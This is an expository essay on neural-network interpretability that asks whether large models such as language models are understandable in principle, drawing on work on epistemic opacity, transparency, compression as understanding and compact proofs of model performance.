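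### A microprocessor with nothing hidden

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the usual methods of neuroscience to a computer chip to test what complete data about a system's lowest level can reveal. The chip was the MOS 6502, which powered the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed its wiring from photographs, so Jonas and Kording could simulate all 3,510 transistors (tiny electronic switches) and record the state of each at every moment. They used three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

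Jonas and Kording imitated studies of brain damage by disabling one transistor at a time and checking whether each of three games still started. For 1,565 transistors, the loss made no difference, and for 1,560 it stopped all three games. Some of the others were necessary for only one game. A neuroscientist might be tempted to call one that only Donkey Kong needed a "Donkey Kong transistor".

Jonas and Kording knew that no transistor in the chip is dedicated to one game. The transistors form general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add numbers, which the games' programs use in different ways. A transistor that is essential only to *Donkey Kong* is probably part of an operation that the other two games don't need when they start. If the researchers had tested a different set of games, the same transistor might have seemed to be for something else.

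Other methods also found real but misleading patterns. The activity of a few transistors varied with the brightness of the latest pixel, much as cells in the visual system respond to light, although these transistors have no direct connection with brightness. When Jonas and Kording averaged the activity over regions of the chip, they saw rhythms like those in brain recordings. A technique that reduces many signals to a few did pick out some meaningful signals, including the clock that synchronises the chip's operations.

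None of the methods revealed how the chip is organised, even though Jonas and Kording had a full record of its operations. An engineer would explain that the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it and carries it out, using registers to hold numbers and adders to combine them.

Jonas and Kording had perfect data about every part of the chip and computers to go through it, but this was not enough for them to understand the chip at the algorithmic level. Their result does not show that the chip is hard to understand, since people designed it and engineers can explain it. Volume may still have been an obstacle, because the chip goes through about a million cycles in a second of play and nobody read through them one by one. Better methods, or experiments designed to test particular ideas about the chip, might also have done better.

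### The patient reader

A defender of the volume claim could object that all these cases underestimate people, because anyone who does sums for years will think about them. On this view, a patient reader of a network's arithmetic needs only enough time to understand it. The reader would soon notice that a certain neuron stays at zero unless two others are active, then see what that neuron contributes, and gradually build up an explanation.

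People often learn this way. Thurston describes reading papers in his own field by looking for the thoughts "between the lines". Once he sees the idea behind several paragraphs of equations, he no longer needs the equations and often feels he could write them out himself. Lamberov adds a third kind of surveyability, "mesoscopic", to the two that Bassler distinguished. It means grasping elementary steps in groups, aided by spatial intuition. If a patient reader could do this with a network's arithmetic, there would be fewer separate things to understand.

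But noticing a pattern takes more than following the steps. A child and a mathematician can both check the six lines about 31, but only the mathematician may see that the 1 is there to make each division leave a remainder. They followed the same steps, so the difference must come from something else, such as what they already know about primes. Thurston says much the same about papers. Readers who know the field recognise familiar ideas in the formulas, but the same formulas are unhelpful and often misleading to outsiders.

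A reader can also notice the wrong things. Jonas and Kording's methods found a real link between certain transistors and the brightness of a pixel, but it had nothing to do with how the chip works. A patient reader would need some way to tell such patterns from the ones that matter, such as forming a hypothesis and changing part of the network to test it. Even a complete record of one run would not replace that kind of scientific investigation.

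The defender can revise the assumption to say that people understand the network if they follow every step and also recognise the patterns that matter. That is much more plausible, and a reader with unlimited time and imagination might eventually do both. But volume would then no longer be the only obstacle, since people might read the whole network and never think of the right way to group the steps.

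## What "understandable in principle" can mean

The claim that a large network is understandable in principle leaves open who is to understand it, with how much time, memory and equipment, and what that person should be able to do afterwards. The same questions arise with ordinary arithmetic. A ten-year-old can in principle multiply two numbers of a thousand digits each if she has a few months and plenty of paper, but she can't do it in her head. Even with the time and paper, she may not be able to explain why the method works.

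### Opacity relative to a knower

The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2008) defined two terms in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements". It is essentially epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. A proof that a student has not yet read is opaque to her, and reading it may be enough to change that, but a process that is essentially opaque to her stays that way as long as her nature stays the same.

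Humphreys, writing about computer simulations, thought that most of them run too quickly and are too complicated for any person or team to repeat or understand the calculations in practice. Crooked Timber's *On Humphreys opacity reverse engineering and social externalities of LLMs* (2026) applies his idea to language models, noting that neither users nor engineers can follow the steps behind an output in real time. That is true, but speed is a poor reason for calling something opaque. As Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, even the simplest calculation on a modern computer is too fast to follow, and anyone can read the log afterwards. The number of steps is a more serious obstacle to understanding.

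Humphreys does not say which elements are relevant, and Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, considers this a serious gap. If the elements of a language model's forward pass are its layers, there are only a few dozen, and anyone with a computer can look up what each one produced. If they are single multiplications, there are billions, but it is doubtful that every one matters. It is also unclear whether a person has to know only that an element exists, or that its result is correct, or what it contributes to the whole. Beisbart proposes instead that a method is opaque to the degree that people find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. On this definition, a network could be opaque for several reasons at once, including the amount of arithmetic.

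### Three readers

The claim that volume is the only obstacle is easiest to defend if the relevant elements are single operations and a reader has to know only that each result is correct. Even then, the answer under Humphreys's definitions depends on the reader.

A person who did one operation every second for 80 years, without sleeping, would complete about 2.5 billion operations, roughly a fortieth of the number Mistral Large 4 performs for one token. If a normal lifespan is part of human nature, the forward pass is essentially opaque to every human.

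A human reader with unlimited time would finish the arithmetic for the token after about 3,100 years, but would by then have forgotten almost all of it. Humphreys's definition concerns what a person knows at one time, so the forward pass would strictly still be opaque to this reader. With written notes, the reader could look up any of the 98 billion results, but whether that is enough depends on the definition. Beisbart discusses Durán and Formanek's version, in which a process is opaque to a person who does not have access to all the steps and cannot survey them. The reader with notes has access to the steps but could hardly survey them.

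With unlimited memory as well as unlimited time, the reader could know every step at once, and no finite computation would be opaque.

This creates a dilemma for anyone who says that large networks are understandable in principle. If the claim is about the unlimited reader, it is true of everything a computer can do in a finite number of steps, including a program that stores the results of a billion coin tosses and prints whichever one the user asks for. We therefore learn almost nothing about a network by calling it understandable in this sense.

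If the claim is about human beings, the amount of arithmetic may be a barrier in principle, and it is misleading to say there is "only" too much of it. Humphreys remarks that humans cannot in principle see atoms. Atoms are merely too small, yet few people would call them visible in principle to the naked eye. He also dismisses as a "philosophical fantasy" the idea that people could in principle work out everything in a simulation without computers.

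A sensible position between the two is that "in principle" means no new kind of ability is necessary. A ten-year-old who can multiply small numbers needs only more of the same ability to multiply enormous ones. In this sense, the claim that people can check a network's arithmetic in principle is both true and worth making. But the same reasoning does not work for understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that tracked every molecule in a glass of water and printed the results on a huge amount of tape. Weinberg asked how anyone would recognise turbulence or temperature in it. Someone who had read half the tape without the concept of temperature would still need that concept, and reading the other half might not supply it.

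### Explanations that nobody understands

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are already explainable, however complex they are. Their argument starts from philosophical accounts of scientific explanation that long predate language models. In the best known account, explaining an event means deducing it from a law and the facts of the case. For example, a steel ball on a table moves because someone has brought a magnet close to it and magnets attract steel. Adding the initial distance, the friction and more detailed laws of motion could make the explanation long enough to fill a book, but it would still be an explanation, because the movement would still follow from the premises.

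Erasmus and colleagues reach the same result for three other accounts, which explain events by statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms made of interacting parts. Their general conclusion, which they call the indefeasibility thesis, is that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable.

Erasmus and colleagues apply this account to a medical network that sorts mammograms by breast density. In a clinic, the network agreed with expert assessments 90 percent of the time. To explain why it put one image in a certain class, they would list all its weights, its layout, the numbers that encode the image and the rule that the network picks the most probable class. The classification then follows by arithmetic. Few people would find this satisfying, and Erasmus and colleagues admit that it may be a bad explanation, but they insist that it is still an explanation.

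This is consistent, but it sets the standard very low. When the input to the nine-parameter network is (0, 0), both neurons are at zero, so the output is 0 whatever the two output weights are, but a full list of parameters still includes those weights. Erasmus and colleagues consider a similar case, in which an explanation of why salt dissolved includes irrelevant claims about hexed salt. They agree that such additions make an explanation worse, but say that the complexity of highly accurate networks is not irrelevant in this way. For a given input, though, some of that complexity can be irrelevant, and the list does not show which part.

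Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they overlooked an influential account on which the thesis is false. The philosopher Philip Kitcher held that scientists explain by deriving many different facts from a few patterns of argument. A trillion numbers that account for one output unify very little. Erasmus and Brunet reply that networks are explainable in a way that should satisfy Kitcher's followers too, and that interpretability methods offer ways to unify. If so, the methods may provide unification that the list of weights alone cannot.

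Even if the thesis is true, it does not support the volume claim, because Erasmus and colleagues distinguish explanation from understanding. Understanding something requires grasping an explanation of it, and people differ in what they can grasp. A system can therefore be too complex for someone to understand even when it can be explained.

On this view, people need interpretation, which means turning an explanation into another that is easier to understand. One example is a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number, so that both −3 and 3 give 3. A person interested only in positive inputs can replace the full explanation with "the output equals the input", which is much simpler and exactly right for those inputs. The indefeasibility thesis does not guarantee that a large network has any such replacement.

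### The algorithm, the code and the run

Two people can both understand a program and know different things about it. Creel distinguishes three kinds of transparency. Functional transparency is knowing what algorithm the program carries out, structural transparency is knowing how the code realises that algorithm, and run transparency is knowing what happened when the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data.

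Knowing that the nine-parameter network counts and corrects would be functional transparency. Knowing that h2 and the weight −2 make the correction would be structural transparency, and knowing that h1 was 2 and h2 was 1 for the input (1, 1) would be run transparency for that case.

Creel argues that people can have any one of these without the others. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons may know their software thoroughly, but they cannot tell from the code whether a cosmic ray changed a stored bit during the flight. Conversely, a person with the weights and the input could trace a small image-recognition network neuron by neuron and predict its answer. According to Creel, that person would still not know how the learned algorithm produces the classification, or how much each neuron contributes to it.

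Someone who worked through a whole forward pass would gain run transparency, but defenders of the volume claim need some reason to think that functional transparency would follow. Creel criticises Humphreys for assuming something similar, that someone who can break a process down into acceptable steps will thereby learn the algorithm. She agrees that checking a long program by hand could take more than a lifetime, but adds that a second source of opacity would remain even for someone who managed it, because they might not understand how all the steps work together.

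Creel recommends finding out which kind of transparency a task requires, since partial transparency may be possible when full transparency is not. An engineer who suspects a faulty processor needs to know about the run, whereas a scientist who hopes to learn something from a network's success needs to know the algorithm. A network could therefore be understandable in principle for the engineer's purposes but not for the scientist's, even if they had the same abilities and time.

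### Yampolskiy's case against full explanation

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people will never fully understand advanced AI systems. He is thinking mainly of superintelligent systems, which would be far more capable than any human. He claims that, for some of their decisions, no human could completely understand a fully accurate explanation.

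He illustrates the conflict between accuracy and comprehensibility with a network that uses a hundred facts about a mortgage applicant. An explanation that included all hundred facts and all the weights would not be very useful. An explanation that mentioned only the one or two most important facts would be inaccurate, because the others also contributed to the decision.

Some decisions can be explained both briefly and accurately. Suppose the network approves an application if its total score is above zero. In one case, the two most important facts together contribute −5, and the other ninety-eight can never add more than 3 in total. A short explanation is then exactly true: those two facts were enough to cause the rejection. But if all hundred facts contribute a little, there may be no short and accurate explanation. Yampolskiy's example doesn't show which situation is more common in real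 networks.

He also gives two more abstract arguments. The first is that some strings of digits have no shorter exact description. This is correct, but it does not show that any particular trained network is like those strings. The second uses Kurt Gödel's theorem that some true statements about numbers have no proof in a given formal system. Yampolskiy compares decisions to such statements and explanations to proofs, and concludes that some decisions have no explanation. But the record of a network's forward pass already proves that its arithmetic leads to its output. There might be no proof that the decision was a good one, but that is a different question from why the network made it.

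Yampolskiy's remarks about human abilities are more persuasive. People can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a machine might hold a trillion. He also suggests that some algorithms may require more intelligence than any person has. People can work around the memory limit by writing things down and grouping many details under one idea, which is how mathematicians understand proofs too long to hold in short-term memory. But this works only where someone has found a good way to group the details, and some algorithms may still be beyond every human mind.

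Yampolskiy writes that people will fail to comprehend some explanations in practice, even though in theory, "given infinite time", they belong to the same class of computing machine as a superintelligent system. He therefore need not disagree with someone who says that a reader with unlimited time could follow any network, only with someone who says that people as they are could do so.

### Readers who get help

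Perhaps "understandable" should mean understandable to a whole research community, since few scientists try to understand everything in their field alone. Even so, a group could follow every step of the arithmetic without anyone learning more about how the model works. If the world's roughly eight billion people shared the 98 billion operations for one token, each would have about twelve to do. At one operation per second, they would finish in twelve seconds, plus the time they spent waiting for one another's results.

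Dividing the work can make a process more opaque. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* finds this idea in the economist Adam Smith. In a rich country, so many people contribute to making ordinary goods that the process as a whole becomes opaque. This can be harder to see in Smith's pin factory, where part of the production happens under one roof and someone can watch the steps. Humphreys sees a parallel with scientific teams in which no single member understands everything, although he thinks the opacity of computer simulations has very different sources.

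A community can understand a network better by dividing up the explaining instead of the arithmetic. One group can work out what a part of the network does and describe it in a sentence, which other groups can then use without repeating the work. Engineers understand computer chips this way, so a processor designer can rely on an adder without thinking about its transistors. But people deliberately built chips from parts with simple descriptions, and gradient descent isn't designed to produce such parts.

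Researchers have also begun to delegate some of the explaining to AI systems. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes an agent, here a language model that directs other programs. One program extracts features from a model's activations and identifies those that mark certain categories, and another proposes explanations of them. The agent then tests and refines these explanations. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) examines whether agents can also help explain circuits.

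*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) describes a system that analyses circuits in language models by designing its own experiments. The system's explanations seemed competitive with earlier analyses by people, but their agreement with the human explanations hid problems with the comparison itself. The human analysis may be incomplete, or a language model doing the analysis may have seen it in training and repeat it without learning anything from the experiments.

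*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a test that does not need an expert's verdict. It judges descriptions of a model's parts by how interchangeable those parts are. The nine-parameter network shows why this could be informative. Suppose an agent described h1 and h2 as two identical counters. If they were, swapping their values would make no difference, but for the input (1, 1) it changes the output from 0 to −3. The test does not solve every problem the paper raises, and the paper presents it only as a first step.

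Ayonrinde and Jaburi hold that someone understands a phenomenon when they grasp an accurate explanation of it. By that standard, people can understand a network that only an AI system has analysed, provided its descriptions are accurate and they can grasp them. If a program labels a feature as representing the Golden Gate Bridge, a person can grasp this immediately and test it by forcing the feature on. She has to trust the program for whatever she does not test, much as mathematicians trusted the computer that checked the cases of the four-colour theorem. This affects how certain she can be of the explanation, but it does not prevent her from understanding it.

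A large number of descriptions poses a different problem. If the program labelled a million features and she spent ten seconds on each label, eight hours a day, she would need almost a year to read them all and would forget most of them. She could instead have the program retrieve the relevant labels whenever she wanted to explain an output, much as a driver can use a navigation system to reach any address in an unfamiliar city without knowing how its districts fit together. To understand the network as a whole, she would need an account far shorter than a million labels, and a large network may not have one.

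## How much there is to understand, and whether it can be shortened

Whether a large network has a short account depends partly on what the account has to cover. Someone who says that there is too much arithmetic may be counting any of three things:

| What they count | Example | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | The whole of Mistral Large 4 | About 1 trillion |
| Operations in one run | One token from Mistral Large 4 | About 98 billion |
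| Possible inputs | Texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | About 10^4,699 |

The last figure comes from 50,000 choices for each of 1,000 tokens, which gives 50,000 to the power of 1,000. That number has 4,699 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 81.

The operations in one run are enough to check a single answer. An account of the network's general behaviour must also cover texts that nobody has typed, and no computer could test more than a tiny fraction of them.

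Still, the parameters determine what the network does with every possible input, so a short list of parameters can cover a huge number of cases. For example, a single neuron with twenty binary inputs, weights of 1 and a bias of −10 can detect whether most of its inputs are 1, for all million or so possible combinations.

### Splitting the network into parts

Each additional input to a neural network multiplies the number of possible input combinations. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022) asks how anyone could understand a function over so large a space without taking an exponential amount of time.

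Ignoring nonsense inputs still leaves too many realistic ones, according to Olah, who once favoured this approach. In almost any photograph, for instance, any object could be entering the frame from any side. Similarly, if only ten of the 50,000 tokens made sense at each point in a text, there would still be 10^1,000 sensible texts of 1,000 tokens. Researchers also can't learn how a large network behaves in general by studying only tiny networks or inputs close to one example.

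Olah answers by comparing neural networks to software that programmers reverse engineer. The programmers often have only the processor instructions, and the software may accept more inputs than anyone could list. They can still understand it because the code is a finite description of what the program does with every input. A network's parameters are also a finite description. There may be hundreds of billions of them, but Olah points out that a compiled operating system is also very large and that people can often work out how one functions.

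A description of a network is only useful if people can understand it. The line "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y stand for. Similarly, a weight specifies how strongly one activation affects another, but that is of little use to someone who doesn't know what the two activations represent. Activations have far too many combinations to study one at a time. Thirty values that can each be on or off have more than a billion. But if each value has its own meaning, thirty descriptions are enough.

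Olah concludes that researchers must split a network's activations into pieces they can understand independently of one another. He considers this more important than finding modules. A program whose memory did not divide into meaningful variables would be far harder to follow than one written as a single giant function.

The argument shows what understanding a large network would require, but Olah only assumes, for the sake of argument, that the required pieces exist. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Olah acknowledges, so researchers look for pieces that are spread over many neurons. They often use dictionary methods, which rewrite activations as combinations of features. If the meaning of each piece depended on all the others, researchers would have to study combinations again.

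Olah does not promise a short explanation either. He expects the work to be at least as difficult as reverse engineering a large, complicated program. A complete list of understandable pieces could still be as long as the million feature labels that nobody can keep in mind, unless the pieces follow a pattern that someone can state briefly.

### Understanding as compression

Some philosophers think that understanding consists of finding such patterns. Wilkenfeld (2019) argues in *Understanding as Compression* that one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that she can generate more useful information about it from a shorter accurate representation. What counts as useful depends on the context. For example, someone who can list the fonts used in a logic textbook knows something about the book, but not the kind of thing a logic teacher is looking for.

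Wilkenfeld gives the example of a fellow graduate student who memorized an entire proof about a system of logic to write it down quickly in an exam. If he had forgotten one step, even a fairly trivial one, he would have been lost. An experienced logician remembers the general structure and a few rules and rebuilds the rest, so she can produce more than the student even though she may have memorized fewer lines.

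Wilkenfeld makes "shorter" precise by borrowing a measure called minimum description length, which adds the length of a general rule to the length of whatever a person must still list once the rule is known. Suppose a sequence of 1,000 digits alternates between 0 and 1 except in three places. It can be described briefly as "it alternates, starting with 0, except at positions 112, 540 and 871". If there were 400 exceptions scattered at random, the rule would be just as short, but the list of exceptions would take up most of the description.

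Computer scientists have a related measure, Kolmogorov complexity, that does not depend on what people find useful. It is the length of the shortest program that prints a given string of digits. *Deep learning as program synthesis* traces the idea to Ray Solomonoff, who used it in the 1960s to define how simple a hypothesis is. A million zeros have very low complexity, because a one-line program can print them. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have no description much shorter than the list itself.

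There are 1,024 strings of ten binary digits but only 1,023 shorter strings, including the empty one, so the ten-digit strings cannot each have a different shorter description. Among binary strings of any given length, fewer than one in 500 can be shortened by ten digits or more. But a trained network is not a random string, because training picks up regularities in the data. There is also no general method for computing Kolmogorov complexity, so failing to find a short description of a network does not prove that none exists.

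A short description can also be useless for understanding. A zip program shortens a file by replacing repeated passages with references to earlier ones and giving common symbols short codes. The zipped copy of a Chinese novel is much shorter than the novel, but it doesn't help a reader who knows no Chinese, and a reader who knows Chinese has to unzip it before reading it.

The same thing happens with the nine-parameter network that computes "exactly one of the two". Its parameters are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, −1, 1, −2 and 0, which a zip program might store as "four 1s, then 0, −1, 1, −2, 0". The explanation that one neuron counts the inputs and the other corrects the count is longer than either list, but only the explanation helps a person predict the effect of switching off the second neuron.

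Training is a more extreme case. Suppose a hundred-line program generates addition problems, sets a network's initial parameters by a fixed rule and trains the network on the problems. Running the program again reproduces every parameter exactly, so the Kolmogorov complexity of the parameters is low no matter how many there are. But someone who reads the program learns how the network was trained and nothing about how it adds.

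Wilkenfeld anticipates the objection that not all compression brings understanding. He replies that his account concerns people, and that the kinds of compression people can use generally do help them understand. This is plausible, but it means that a description's length alone doesn't determine whether it brings understanding. Lawrence, El-Shazly and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding biology in the age of artificial intelligence*, set Wilkenfeld's account beside one from the philosopher Henk de Regt, who holds that one mark of understanding is the ability to predict roughly what will happen without doing the exact calculation. A zip file fails de Regt's test because nobody can predict anything from it without unpacking it.

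### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

If understanding requires compression, a network that can't be compressed can't be understood. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) suspect that networks that do difficult things well can't be compressed.

Lillicrap and Kording begin by comparing tic-tac-toe with Go. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 different games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. For Go, nobody knows a compact way to judge at a glance how good a position is. People have long tried to condense the game into instruction books, with little success. Lillicrap and Kording think that perfect play would need a very large number of rules, and that a player who knew the most important ones would still miss a great deal.

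One reason given for thinking that Go has no short strategy is the number of possible games, which is more than 10 to the power 10^48. Knowledge that ruled out half of them would make almost no difference. But a huge number of games does not by itself rule out a short strategy. Imagine two piles of a million stones each. The players take turns removing as many stones as they like from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. The number of possible games is enormous, yet the second player can always win by making the piles equal again after each of the first player's moves. The case that Go has no short strategy therefore depends mainly on the fact that nobody has found one.

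Go has a short description in Kolmogorov's sense, because a brief program could play perfectly by trying every possible continuation. In practice that program would never finish choosing its first move, so Lillicrap and Kording ask for a compact way of judging a position immediately, which a trained network provides. A description can replace the network only if it is both short and quick to use.

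Lillicrap and Kording's argument about everyday knowledge is stronger. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. No one could derive these facts from a principle, so people must learn them from the world. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and Lillicrap and Kording estimate that they may store megabytes of information about each. A network with similar knowledge has to store it too.

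Lillicrap and Kording also report attempts to shrink networks that recognise objects in photographs. Researchers could not readily compress them below about 100,000 free parameters, which a person could read aloud in 28 hours at one a second. Lillicrap and Kording stress that even these compressed networks are not understandable in any meaningful sense, nor are the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits. This counts against the claim that volume is the only obstacle, though running such a network by hand would take far longer than reading its parameters.

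Lillicrap and Kording doubt that any concept could summarize a brain the way temperature summarizes the motion of the molecules in a glass of water. The atoms of a gas are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of what happened to them, whereas each brain cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. The units of a trained network also differ from one another, so the same doubt applies to them.

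In "What does it mean to understand a neural network?", Timothy Lillicrap and Konrad Kording recommend studying how networks and brains learn, because the rules of learning are short. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. But they concede that the code doesn't explain how the trained network distinguishes a cat from a dog. They also leave open the possibility that someone will find a language for describing trained networks that is good enough for people to write a powerful network directly, without training it.

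### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott make a similar case using file sizes in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025). The weights of today's most advanced models take up terabytes. An explanation that a person could hold in short-term memory would have to fit into about a paragraph, which is less than a kilobyte, and a terabyte is a billion kilobytes. They argue that if such a short explanation existed, people could probably simplify the model enormously and would not have needed such a complex one. They quote the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could decide whether a picture contains a pedestrian, people would have solved the problem long ago.

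A paragraph almost certainly can't explain everything a language model does, but it couldn't fully explain most things that people understand either. Engineers understand operating systems without holding a whole one in short-term memory, because they learn the overall design and look up the parts when they need them. Olah expects explanations of networks to be like this.

A short explanation also wouldn't necessarily replace the model, because it can rely on what the reader already knows and leave out details that the mechanism needs to run. For example, "This part sorts the list" is shorter than any program that sorts lists, but it can't be run to sort one.

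Hendrycks and Hiscott's argument is stronger for unusual cases. They accept that researchers can compress a model a good deal by identifying its main features. But this leaves out the many rare cases that no simple rule covers, and dangerous behavior often occurs in those cases. The sequence with 400 exceptions has the same problem, because "it alternates" conveys the general idea but can't be relied on to give the digit at position 112.

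How much compression is acceptable therefore depends on why someone wants to understand the network. Someone curious about how a machine can write a poem may be content to ignore the exceptions, but someone who must guarantee that the machine will never do a certain thing can't ignore them. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather start from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems rather than single molecules. That is also compression, so it too may miss rare cases.

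### The engine and the Corolla

Arguments about balloons and terabytes treat the facts a network stores and the machinery that uses them as one thing. Much of a language model's content consists of facts, and the machinery can be easy to understand even when the facts are impossible to compress. For example, a program might answer questions about capital cities by looking them up in a table of 200 countries. The table can't be shortened much, because nobody could deduce from the other rows that the capital of Australia is Canberra. Yet one sentence explains how the program works, and the same sentence would explain it if the table had a million rows.

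Nothing in a language model marks where the table ends and the program begins. The same parameters may store facts and process them, and much of the processing may consist of special cases. The reply shows that a network full of incompressible facts could still have simple machinery, but experiments are needed to find out whether real language models do.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, the interpretability researcher compares himself to a seventeenth-century scholar faced with a Toyota Corolla, who has no idea how such a thing could move at all. The scholar would want to know the principle of the combustion engine. He would not need a description of every plate and cable, and he would have no reason yet to worry about how long or how accurate the blueprint should be. Similarly, Bushnaq wants a sketch of a program that could talk and that he could write himself, without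 using a training procedure to find the numbers.

One commenter doubts that any such sketch exists. The commenter thinks something close to it may exist but would be disappointing, while an account that really explained a language model might be extremely complex. Another asks how much worse than GPT-4 the program could be, at which tasks, and how many lines it could have. Without answers, it is hard to say what would count as success.

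Other commenters suggest starting with TinyStories, a set of very small language models that write children's stories. One of them, with a single layer and 21 million parameters, works mostly by continuing common pairs and triples of words, according to one commenter. In one of its stories, a boy called Caleb is eating an onion when Caleb appears with a magical lake. Models with two layers write more coherent stories. The commenters disagree about whether a full account of such a model would reveal a unified mechanism or only a collection of rules of thumb, and whether it would help much in understanding GPT-4.

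Jason Gross, who works on both interpretability and the formal verification of software, raises a different objection in a reply collected in *All of Jason Gross's Comments + Replies*. He says that Bushnaq is thinking of the wrong length, and that people need to shorten the record of every step the network takes on every piece of its training data, not the list of weights, which is only the source code. For a model like Mistral Large 4 and a trillion tokens of training text, that record would contain about 10^23 operations, roughly a hundred billion times the number of parameters.

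The record of every run is a better measure of what an explanation has to cover than the number of parameters. A network with few parameters can still be hard to explain if it uses each one for many purposes, and a network with many may do the same simple thing with most of them. The record is also larger than the 98 billion operations for one token, which show little about the network's general behaviour, and smaller than a record covering all 10^4,699 possible inputs, most of which are gibberish.

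Gross adds that the scholar could learn a lot from a complete description of the moving car if he knew that sparks can jump between pieces of metal and that petrol burns and expands. The description would eventually convince him that the car can move, and the only difficulty left would be "fitting the explanation into their head all at once". Gross says that for networks, people already have the corresponding building blocks, which are the arithmetic operations.

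That comes close to saying that there is only too much arithmetic. But the scholar, like the patient reader of a network's arithmetic, would have to work out what to leave out, because the description would cover the engine and the rattling of a loose number plate in equal detail. Gross himself connects understanding with compressing the explanation.

### Measuring an explanation by the length of a proof

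In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested the connection between compression and understanding on networks small enough to allow strict proofs. They trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to output the largest of K numbers. They used four values of K and repeated the training from different starting values, using 151 random seeds, to see whether their proofs still worked.

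Each proof shows that a network's accuracy is at least a certain figure, called a lower bound. A bound is tight if it is close to the true accuracy. According to slides from the Topos Institute (2024), each proof has two parts. The first is a general argument that a certain calculation gives a valid bound for any network of this kind, whatever its weights. The second, which makes up most of the proof's length, is a record of that calculation for the particular network.

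The simplest proof of a network's accuracy runs the network on every possible input and counts the correct answers. If each input is a list of four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are 16,777,216 inputs. A fifth number would raise the total to more than a billion. At the opposite extreme, one could simply note that accuracy is never below zero. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a graph of the results with these two proofs at opposite corners. Checking every input gives the tightest bound but takes very long, while the trivial proof is short but gives no useful bound.

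To do better than either, a proof has to use some knowledge of how the network works. Suppose the network pays more attention to larger numbers and then copies the one that receives the most attention. For each possible largest number, a proof can identify the other numbers that would interfere most and show that the network still gives the right answer. This also covers every list with the same largest number and less interference, without running the network on them. If the proof fails for the worst case, it can't count those lists as correct, even if the network gets most of them right, so the bound falls below the true accuracy.

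Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies by their length and the tightness of their bounds. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the network's mechanism. The bounds were tighter when that understanding was more faithful to what the network does. So someone who understands the network can shorten the proof without loosening the bound as much.

This is the best evidence so far that compression and understanding go together in neural networks. It also avoids the problem with zip files, which is that a zipped list of weights is short but can't be used to prove anything about the network's behaviour until someone unpacks it and does the calculation. In another comment, Gross asks what would be wrong with using "proof" as the formal definition of an explanation. One problem is that checking every input would then count as an explanation, although nobody would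 learn from it how the network finds the largest number. Gross can answer that it is a very poor explanation because it is so long.

The experiment does not show that a computer can find understanding just by searching for short proofs, because people had to think of the strategies and already knew what the network was supposed to do. There is no comparable statement of what it would mean for a language model to be right about everything.

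Gross and colleagues identify what they call compounding structureless errors as the main obstacle to using the method on larger networks. A simple account of a network usually leaves small differences from the actual numbers, with no pattern that a proof could use. The proof must therefore allow for the possibility that all these errors add up instead of cancelling. A hundred errors of up to 0.1 each could total 10, although with random signs they would typically total about 1 or less. The allowance grows as later steps build on earlier ones, until the proof may no longer establish anything useful. Another obstacle, which the Topos Institute slides list as an open problem, is that the length of proofs grows exponentially with the number of layers.

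ARC responds by relaxing the demand for proof. A heuristic explanation may treat leftover errors as random unless there is a reason to think otherwise, so it doesn't have to account for the worst case. ARC judges such an explanation by adding the surprise in the explanation itself to the surprise that remains once someone accepts it. Like minimum description length, this measure penalizes explanations that are long or leave too much unexplained. A heuristic explanation's conclusions are less certain than a proof's, which matters most for the rare cases that worry Hendrycks and Hiscott.

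Bushnaq has also worked on a method that tries to minimize description length. In AXRP's *41* (2025), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lee Sharkey discusses a paper he wrote with Bushnaq, Dan Braun and others. Their method splits a network's parameters, rather than its activations, into components that add up to the original network, are as simple as possible and are needed only a few at a time for any one input. The description of a single run can then be short even if the full list of components is long. That description is closer to the length Gross had in mind than to a blueprint of the whole car.

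The notes to episode 40 of the podcast AXRP, a March 2025 interview with Gross, list two papers that extend the work on compact proofs. One applies these proofs to networks that have learned operations from group theory, a branch of algebra. The other, *Modular addition without black-boxes*, is about networks that add numbers as on a clock face. It shortens the explanation of their ordinary neurons by treating what they compute as an approximate integral.

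## A small network whose arithmetic has been explained

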